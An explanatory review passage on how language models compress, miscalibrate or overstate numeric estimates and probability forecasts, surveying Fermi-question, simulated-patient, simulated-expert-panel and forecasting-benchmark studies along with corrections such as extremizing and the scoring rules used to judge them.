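When the estimates and the true values have the same spread, both slopes equal r, so any imperfect estimator seems to compress. *Regressive Judgment* argues more generally that judgments must be regressive whenever they correlate imperfectly with the variable used to predict them. That holds exactly when both variables are in standard units. The table shows how the two slopes distinguish several cases, the first three of which use a correlation of 0.9.

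| Estimator | Estimate on truth | Truth on estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average, with random error | 1 | 0.81 |
| Same spread as the true values | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best compromise between evidence and range | 0.81 | 1 |
| Students' averages, told 50,000 | 0.42 | 1.89 |

Symmetric random error on the logarithmic scale can lower the first slope if people allow for their uncertainty by giving estimates closer to the middle, or if the possible answers have a limit, but it doesn't do so by itself. For example, botulism killed two people a year, so an estimate can easily be 100 times too high but can't be 100 times too low unless someone gives an answer below one. Errors in the recorded true values also lower the slope.

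A second slope above 1 is better evidence of excessive compression, because stretching the estimates would then make them more accurate. The students' averages give a second slope well above 1. But averaging across people cancels much of their individual error, and Hertwig and colleagues found the reversal in individual estimates.

The choice of questions also affects the slope, because the best compromise between the evidence and the middle value is closer to the middle when the true values cover a narrower range. If an estimator's evidence is typically off by a factor of 3, its slope is about 0.8 when the true values typically differ from the middle by a factor of 10, but only 0.5 when they typically differ by a factor of 3.

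### Three faults that can look alike

Estimates can be wrong even if their range isn't compressed. If the true values are 10, 1,000 and 100,000, estimates of 30, 3,000 and 300,000 are all three times too high, so their centre is wrong, but their slope on a logarithmic scale is 1. Estimates of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 have a compressed range, with a slope of 0.5, although their average error on that scale is zero. An estimator can also give intervals that are too narrow, whatever the slope, and researchers can only detect this if they ask for a range as well as a single number.

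### Fermi questions

No one seems to have published a repeat of the cause-of-death experiment with language models. The closest test uses Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 529 such questions to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each question about 350 times, with reasoning modes off. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The researchers fitted the error, log E − log T, against log T and found slopes from −0.21 to −0.48. Adding 1 gives the slope of log E against log T, which ranged from 0.79 to 0.52.

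The typical model was right on average at about 2 million. For lines through that point, the two extreme slopes imply these estimates:

| True value | Estimate, slope 0.79 | Estimate, slope 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,900 | 38,000 |
| 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| 1 billion | 270 million | 51 million |

Lack of knowledge can explain these slopes, but the randomness of single answers can't, because the researchers used each model's median error over its many answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič also fitted the true values against the estimates, and that slope was below 1 too. Stretching the estimates would therefore have made them less accurate, which was not the case for the students' averages. The models' estimates are closer to the middle than the true values are, but given how inaccurate they are, they should be closer still.

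The point where overestimates turn into underestimates also changed with the questions. In a set of 15 questions about objects in containers, with true answers from 13 to 382, it was about 800 instead of 2 million. This shift fits a model that leans toward typical answers for each kind of question better than one with a fixed compressed scale, which would keep the point in the same place, but 15 questions are too few to be conclusive.

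### Errors that averaging can't remove

Compression accounts for only a small part of what these models get wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of each answer into three parts:

error = μ + c + u,

where μ is the model's overall bias, c is the further error that all its answers to one question share, and u is the variation between answers. If A is the variance of c across questions and B the average variance of u, the mean of N answers has an expected squared error of

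μ² + A + B/N.

Averaging more answers shrinks only the last term. In the typical model, A made up 91% of A + B, so 30 answers were about as useful as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been both independent and unbiased, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

The linear trend with size explained a median of only 17% of A. With that trend removed, the errors of different models on the same questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Like the students who misjudged diabetes and homicide, the models overestimated some quantities and underestimated others of similar size, and they largely agreed on which. Similar training text or features of the questions could cause this. Wrong answers in the key are unlikely to be the main reason, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed little.

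When five copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own, their disagreement fell by 93% but A hardly changed. Agreement between copies of a model is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is right. The study can detect both a wrong centre and a compressed range because it can measure bias and slope. It didn't evaluate intervals, include the leading models of 2026, or test whether longer reasoning would reduce the shared errors.

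### Intervals that miss

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on FermiEval. This is a set of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and the answers are powers of ten. The models were asked for intervals that should contain the true answer 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8% of the time. On average, the 99% intervals contained it only 65% of the time.

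GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the correct answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals did so only 64% of the time. If errors followed a bell curve, a 99% interval would need to be 1.57 times as wide as a 90% one, but these figures imply that the model widened its intervals by about 2%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of the range of possible answers, so its intervals miss the tails at any requested confidence level.

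An interval can miss because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong, and a low hit rate doesn't show which. Fortuna and Bertalanič used the same 500 test questions and found a compressed range in all 15 of their models, so compression may explain some of FermiEval's misses. If so, the true answer should mostly lie below the interval for small quantities and above it for large ones. Epstein and colleagues report how many intervals missed but not on which side. They brought the hit rate close to its target by adding a margin to both ends of each interval, sized to fit the model's misses on other questions. This correction works whatever caused the misses, but it doesn't move the centre.

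### Statistics that nobody has published

The answers to some Fermi questions may be in models' training data. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using 178 statistics computed from large datasets on pay, company finance and health. Most of the statistics describe unusual groups. One is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Six models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, gave a probability distribution for each statistic.

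The researchers compared these distributions with estimates from small random samples of the same data. The table shows how often o4-mini's central estimate was closer to the truth than the sample's.

| Data | Against 5 cases | Against 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 37% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 38% |

The finance result probably reflects the data as much as the model. A few companies raise enormous sums, so even the average of 30 companies can be far from the true average. Overall, Renda and colleagues found that a model's estimate was about as useful as data from five cases. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

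OpenEstimate can detect wrong centres and badly chosen widths. Researchers could also use it to look for a compressed range by comparing how far a model's estimate for a group is from the general average with how far the group's true average is. They would have to allow for how the groups were chosen, because Renda and colleagues included only those whose average differs from the general one by at least 5%. A sensible estimator that doesn't know this will tend to stay too close to the general average.

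### Simulated patients

In *OPENESTIMATE*, the models estimated averages directly. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four models act as individual patients and then calculated the averages. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 filled in a depression questionnaire for people of 120 demographic types, 28,800 times in all. Scores run from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for treatment.

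The models overstated depression in every group for which Keough had national survey data, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. About 18% of simulated patients reached the threshold, compared with 7.5% of adults. The prompts described a screening, where people tend to score higher than in a household survey. Keough estimates that about half of the excess would remain after allowing for this.

This is a wrong centre, and the evidence for a compressed range is mixed:

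| Group | Survey average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 |

The gap between low and high incomes grew from 2.0 to 4.8 points in the models' estimates. The ratio between the two groups hardly changed, because the models roughly doubled every average, and the logarithmic slope between the groups is 1.04. But the low-income descriptions also mentioned Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Low-income adults on Medicaid average 5.52, and using that figure lowers the slope to 0.74.

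The simulations didn't scale the racial gaps uniformly either. In the survey, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults and Hispanic adults 0.24 points higher, but both gaps vanished in the simulations. The gap for Asian adults, who scored lower, grew from 0.76 points to 1.07, whereas compression would have shrunk all three gaps.

The simulated patients also avoided extreme scores. None of the 14,400 non-transgender patients scored 20 or more, although about one adult in 170 does. But each model received the same short descriptions over and over, so its answers couldn't vary as much as real people's. The study therefore can't show whether the models would give intervals that are too narrow.

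### Panels of simulated experts

Some risks have no survey data to check estimates against, so researchers ask panels of experts to estimate them. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each playing a different kind of specialist.

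These panels were first tested on measured quantities, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of computer security tasks. The panel estimated one agent's success rate after seeing the other agents' results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the measured rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average.

These correlations can't rule out compression, but Lorenz and Fritz also grouped the estimates by size and compared each group with the measured rates. The average difference was 1.6 to 4.1 points, so the range of estimates is unlikely to be badly compressed. The largest deviation was in the top group on one set of tasks, where the held-out agent had done better than every agent shown to the panel. The ranges that panel members gave as plausible contained the true rate 39% to 80% of the time, but the prompt didn't specify a confidence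 level, so these ranges can't be scored like FermiEval's intervals.

When a risk has no measured rate, estimates of it can only be compared with those of human experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts and a set of simulated experts how much AI would help criminals carry out a ransomware attack. The study described the AI's ability by the hardest test task it could solve. The simulated experts came close to the human experts on probabilities but often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and they expressed less uncertainty. Their estimates of total risk were also lower, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder.

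A compressed range would produce this widening gap, but so would human experts exaggerating the most dangerous cases, and nobody knows the true risk. The result also depends on the model. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the number of attackers and attacks for the more capable AI systems, while GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the human figures.

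One gap came from the wording of a question. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and the question was about the size of a payment. Four of the five members of each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, so their estimates were too low. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Without the panel's written reasons, the researchers could easily have mistaken the low estimates for a general tendency to underestimate large sums.

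Murray's group asked two human panels how likely an attacker would be to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI systems of increasing ability. Lorenz and Fritz later repeated the exercise with panels simulated by language models. The models' estimates rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks, as the human ones had. GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

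Agreement among the panel members is less informative. In the repeat of the ransomware study, specialists played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before they read the summary and 0.5 points afterwards. The same specialist played by different models still differed by 4.4 points after the summary. A panel built from one model can therefore nearly agree even when another model would give a noticeably different answer.

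## Forecasts made with language models

Nobody knows the true probability of a one-off event, but forecasts of many such events can be scored once the outcomes are known. On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasting systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Some systems' forecasts stay too close to 50%, which looks like compression, but others are overconfident. There is little evidence about events with probabilities below 5%.

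### AI forecasters and people

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, called bots, answer the same questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.94). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the near-tie depends on picking good bots.

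Averages can also hide differences between questions. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were slightly ahead on numeric questions and slightly behind on yes/no ones, but there were too few questions of either type to draw a firm conclusion.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in July 2026. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

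However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, criticised the comparison in *Not So Fast* and also objected that the AI systems follow market prices. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but both points are reasonable.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the open question is now how well language models' forecasting accuracy carries over to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

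### Too cautious or too confident

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Compression toward 50% would make forecasts too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which ten agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervisor reconciles their answers. They found that models often state about 60% when the true probability is more like 85%, and go no higher than 95% when the outcome is certain. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models too cautious.

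Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found a different pattern in 12 models on Metaculus questions. The models were fairly well calibrated for events with less than a 10% chance, but mostly overconfident about events they considered likely, whereas compression would make them underconfident about likely events. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to about 70%, then became much too confident. Qwen3-32B was almost certain of events that happened only half the time.

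The direction of the error also depended on the prompt. When Lu asked for a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, both Claude Sonnet models became underconfident, assigning a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. A fixed internal scale for probability would not explain this change.

Forecasts near 50% don't by themselves show that a model is hedging, because a model that knows little should stay there. We can check this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. For a calibrated forecaster with forecasts q,

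expected Brier score = 0.25 − average of (q − 0.5)².

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on 100 forecasting questions without giving them any news. With a plain prompt, the root-mean-square distance of the forecasts from 50% was 19 percentage points. A calibrated forecaster with that spread would have a Brier score of about 0.214, and the models' average across all prompts was 0.216. The models seem to have stayed about as close to 50% as their limited knowledge justified, although this check could miss errors that cancel out across different probability ranges.

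A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning increased the distance to 25 points. Calibrated forecasts at that distance would score 0.187, but the actual forecasts scored about 0.246, so the prompt made them more extreme without making them more informative.

Models can also be badly overconfident about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving 87 open geometry conjectures that it had chosen. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). It was overconfident in every range of probabilities, though it tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve. The estimates were too high overall, and moving them further from 50% would make most of them worse.

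### The gap below 5%

None of these studies shows whether forecasts of 1% or 3% are calibrated. Lu's result for unlikely events combines all forecasts below 10%, which can hide large relative errors. Suppose a model gives 50 events a 1% chance and another 50 a 9% chance. If the true probability is 0.2% for the first group and 9% for the second, we should expect 4.6 of the 100 events to happen instead of 5, a difference too small to detect.

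Even with a separate group for rare events, the test needs many questions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 independent events a 3% chance and none of them happens. If 3% were the true chance, the probability of that result would be about 5%, which is barely enough evidence to call the forecasts too high. For forecasts of 0.5%, equally strong evidence would require about 600 events, none of which happened. Most questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus are about events whose outcomes are in real doubt, so it is hard to collect that many rare events there.

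### Stretching forecasts on the log-odds scale

If forecasts are too close to 50%, a simple correction is to stretch them on the log-odds scale. For a forecast q, the corrected forecast q′ satisfies

ln(q′/(1 − q′)) = a · ln(q/(1 − q)) + b.

Platt scaling uses this formula, usually with a and b estimated from past forecasts and their outcomes. Extremizing means using a slope a above 1, often with b = 0. If a forecaster compresses log-odds with slope γ and a crossover at 50%, setting a = 1/γ undoes the compression exactly.

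Alur and colleagues use b = 0 and a = √3, or about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed for combining forecasts. This correction would undo a slope of about 0.58. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which the correction raises to 4^1.73, or about 11 to 1, giving a forecast of 92%.

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 80% | 92% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
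| 5% | 0.61% |
| 1% | 0.035% |

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters scored 0.1110 without a correction. Forecasts between 60% and 80% improved most, followed by those between 20% and 40%.

The improvement doesn't prove that each model's forecasts were compressed, because Alur and colleagues had averaged ten of them. Averages can be too cautious even when every forecast is calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, find independent evidence, and both arrive at 80%. Their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but their average is still 80%. Stretching also improved the superforecasters' median, with a best slope of 1.72.

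Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) later got the opposite result in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. When they applied the same slope to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with a news search, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They used single forecasts instead of averages, which may explain part of the difference, but the model and the questions had changed too. Averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%.

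*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling for a system based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5 showed small gains, mostly on questions where the model didn't see a crowd forecast. So the correction that helped one system can fail to help another, or make it worse.

A more flexible correction can depend on the question. It could adjust a 5% forecast for an election differently from a 5% forecast for an earthquake, which a single slope can't do. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small language model to revise another model's forecast after reading the question. They trained it on 7,824 past questions, using both the outcomes and people's forecasts. The revised forecasts were generally more accurate and better calibrated than those from standard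 corrections.

### When stretching harms forecasts of rare events

Stretching changes small probabilities by much larger factors than moderate ones. If a model correctly forecasts a 1% chance, a slope of √3 lowers the forecast to 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900, which is nearly 30 times too low.

The average score may still improve. The error on the 1% event adds only 0.00009 to the expected Brier score. If the same correction raises a forecast from 70% to 81% when the true probability is 80%, it lowers the expected score by 0.0098, about 100 times as much. A slope chosen for its effect on the average score therefore depends almost entirely on moderate probabilities, and it can make forecasts of rare events much worse without anyone noticing.

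Stretching is sometimes the wrong remedy for forecasts of rare events that are too high. Models tend to round, and if a model gives 1% for both a 0.3% risk and a 1.2% risk, stretching will produce the same corrected value for both. Some systems also have built-in limits. Murphy's system, for example, raises any submitted probability below 2% to 2%. Stretching that figure would produce 0.12%, whether the model gave 1% or 0.01%.

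The correction can also make related forecasts contradict one another. If exactly one of ten equally likely outcomes must happen, the correct forecasts are 10% each. A slope of √3 lowers each to 2.2%, so they add up to 22% instead of 100%. In Yuan and colleagues' test, stretching increased contradictions of this kind by 28%.

### What common scores miss

The Brier score barely registers large relative errors in small probabilities. If an event has true probability p, a forecast of q increases the expected Brier score by

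(q − p)².

Forecasting 3% for a 0.5% risk therefore worsens the score by an average of only 0.025², or about 0.0006, although the estimate is six times too high. If a tenth of the questions in a benchmark had this error, correcting all of them would improve the average score by 0.00006. The difference in score between Alur and colleagues' system and the superforecasters was more than 50 times that improvement.

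The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, measured in units called nats. The expected cost of a wrong forecast is

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| True probability | Forecast | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
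| 0.5% | 3% | 0.0006 | 0.016 |
| 0.5% | 0.08% | 0.00002 | 0.005 |

The Brier score penalises the first two errors equally, but the logarithmic score penalises the second about 13 times as much. Metaculus bases its head-to-head scores on the logarithmic score, multiplied by 100. On that scale, forecasting 3% for a 0.5% risk loses about 1.6 points, more than the gap between the bots and the professionals in the summer of 2026.

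The last row shows a forecast that is six times too low. Both scores penalise it less than one that is six times too high, even though underestimating the risk may be the worse mistake for someone planning for a disaster. The logarithmic score also becomes infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0%, which gives developers a reason to keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%. A lower limit of 2% avoids that penalty but prevents forecasts of smaller risks.

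*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces scoring rules for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude. They are meant for estimates of how often a language model produces a rare output. They could also be useful for forecasts of world events, though no score can make up for having too few events.

### Fast growth that stops

A score can also hide large errors in forecasts of quantities. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger had about 30 models forecast quantities that grow quickly and may then fall. At long range, the more capable models generally gave worse forecasts.

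For each series, a model gave five percentiles of its forecast, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score at every threshold and adds up the results. They compared each model's average score with its results on standard AI benchmarks. In the table, a positive rank correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

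| Series | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game | longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics that peak and decline | up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with a similar fall | 210 steps | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
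| Measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |

The linear control shows that a sudden fall reverses the usual advantage of better models only if the growth before it accelerates. Influenza gave weak positive correlations, +0.14 for modern data and +0.22 for historical epidemics, neither distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues attribute these results to influenza's slower growth. Even the most explosive historical influenza epidemics had a median overshoot of only about threefold. The historical comparison included seven models, so it is weak evidence on its own.

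The loss of accuracy came mainly from the 90th-percentile forecasts. More capable models detected the growth more clearly and raised the top of their range in response, while the bottom changed little. In the strategy game, the correlation for the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest.

A simple case shows how the penalty works. Suppose cases will be 10,000 if growth continues and 1,000 if it stops. For a 90th percentile, the standard penalty is 0.1 for each case by which the forecast is too high and 0.9 for each case by which it is too low:

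| 90th percentile | Penalty if growth stops | Penalty if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 7,200 |
| 10,000 | 900 | 0 |

The higher forecast is better on average whenever growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing. So a high upper tail is not in itself a mistake, and a forecast can look poor simply because growth happened to stop.

The study's simulated epidemics always declined, and the researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trends had broken. They did not select measles seasons by severity, but each measles series still covered a peak and a decline. In the basic tests, the models received only unlabelled numbers, with no indication that these numbers described an epidemic.

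Context helped in some cases. Adding a sentence that said the numbers described a communicable disease raised the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date raised the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. But naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise Brazilian prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high. Models identified the inflation crises in 46 of 48 separate questions, so they had relevant knowledge that they didn't use in their forecasts.

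CRPS is measured in the units of the series, so a few very large overshoots can dominate a model's average. On the measles data, five models had average scores above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks. A model could do better than another in most seasons and still rank below it. Scoring the logarithms of the values would weight errors of the same ratio more equally.

The researchers also compared versions of Llama-3.1 to separate the effects of size and post-training. Both larger size and post-training made long-range forecasts of the simulated epidemics worse. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

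Yes/no questions about the same strategy games gave the opposite ranking, with more capable models scoring better (a correlation of +0.45). The correlation was similar (+0.50) when the researchers calculated Brier scores from the models' percentiles for the quantities that could decline. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, a model that expects 10,000 and one that expects 10 million can give the same probability and get the same score. ForecastBench uses yes/no questions, so good results there don't show that a system can forecast how large an epidemic will become. The institute planned to add percentile questions in the fall of 2026.

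### People usually underestimate exponential growth

In experiments published in 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series. The participants' estimates were far too low, and it was not unusual for two thirds to be less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to the participants did not help.

Part of the error is that people underestimate the growth rate, and the effect of this mistake compounds over time. If a quantity starts at 100 and doubles every month, it reaches 102,400 after ten months. Someone who assumes it grows by half each month will expect about 5,800, less than 6% of the correct figure.

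The more capable models in Merrill and colleagues' study erred in the other direction, following the growth too far. That is hard to reconcile with a compressed sense of size that makes models underestimate large numbers. But the study included no people, and its task differed from Wagenaar and Sagaria's. Wagenaar and Sagaria's series had a correct continuation, while the growth in Merrill and colleagues' series stopped. A person who underestimates growth would do badly on the first task but might do well on the second without having predicted that the growth would stop.

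### Prompts against anchoring and rounding

Telling a model to avoid a bias has done little to improve its forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. The table shows the estimated change in Brier score for five of those prompts.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
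| Avoid anchoring | +0.001 |
| Avoid round numbers | +0.011 |
| Reason like a Bayesian | +0.030 |

Only the harm from the Bayesian prompt was statistically significant, though another prompt, which asked the model to propose and evaluate several answers, was about as harmful. The frequency result would be significant on its own (p ≈ 0.01), but testing 37 prompts makes such results more likely to occur by chance, and correcting for this raised p to 0.13. In a second experiment, which also included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no combination of prompts reliably helped.

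The test provides little evidence about whether a model can resist an anchor, because the plain prompt contained only the question and instructions for the answer, with no crowd forecast or other obvious anchor.

It was also too small to detect a benefit from less rounding. If rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points adds errors spread evenly between −2.5 and +2.5 points, it worsens the Brier score by an average of 0.0002. The uncertainty in each estimate was about 0.005, 25 times as large. Rounding matters most for rare events, where an improvement would hardly have changed the Brier score anyway.

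### Checks for people who use AI forecasts

Averaging several independent runs is the best-supported way to improve a forecast. In Alur and colleagues' tests, the average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and a single forecast 0.1182 (lower is better), and Yuan and colleagues found a similar benefit. The median did as well as the mean, but the two can differ greatly for rare events. If nine runs give 0.5% and one gives 10%, the median is 0.5% and the mean is 1.45%, so the outlier's reasons are worth reading before it is discarded.

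For risks below about 5%, users can ask for decimals, odds such as 1 in 300, or the expected number of events in 10,000 similar cases. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots asks for a probability from 0 to 100, which encourages whole percentages. The other formats let a model express smaller risks, but their effect on the accuracy of rare-event forecasts is untested. Schoenegger and colleagues' frequency prompt concerned the model's reasoning, and they scored it on ordinary questions.

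Asking a model about the same risk over different periods can reveal an inflated small probability. If a risk stays constant at 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one event in ten years is 4.9%. At 3% a year, it is 26%. Forecasts of 3% for one year and 5% for ten are therefore inconsistent, unless the risk is expected to fall sharply. Yuan and colleagues used similar logical relations to improve forecasts, but only forcing the numbers to agree helped much less than also considering the model's reasons. Nobody seems to have tested this check on rare risks.

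It also makes sense to ask the model for a forecast before showing it what the crowd thinks. Seeing the crowd's forecast can improve the model's. On 76 market questions, showing Alur and colleagues' system the market price improved its Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075, while the price alone scored 0.096. But a forecast made without the price shows what the model adds. On 1,610 questions from busier markets, combining the two forecasts, with about one third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the market, scored 0.106, compared with 0.126 for the system alone and 0.111 for the market alone. It remains untested whether combining the two afterwards works better than showing the model the price.

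People with a record of past forecasts can estimate their own correction instead of using a slope of √3, but the past questions should resemble the ones they want to forecast. Alur and colleagues got a score of 0.1104 when they fitted the correction to a different set of questions, and 0.1071 when they fitted it to other questions from the same benchmark. The correction should also be rechecked when the model or the number of runs changes. For rare events, it needs a separate test with the logarithmic score, and most users won't have enough cases for one. Without enough cases, leaving small probabilities uncorrected is safer than stretching them by a rule derived from forecasts near 70%.

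Past questions are useful for correcting a model's forecasts only if the model doesn't already know the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how outcomes can leak through training data or search results. A model that has seen the outcomes will seem to deserve more confidence than it does, and a correction based on those questions will make its forecasts of unknown outcomes too extreme.

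For quantities that are growing quickly, users need more than a single probability. They can ask the model for several percentiles, tell it what the numbers represent, and compare the 90th percentile with how similar episodes ended. Merrill and colleagues' results support telling the model what the numbers represent, although this doesn't always help. A general warning that the trend might not continue made no difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation and only partly helped for house prices. It might work better to ask for the probability that growth will stop, then for separate forecasts if it stops and if it continues, but this is untested.
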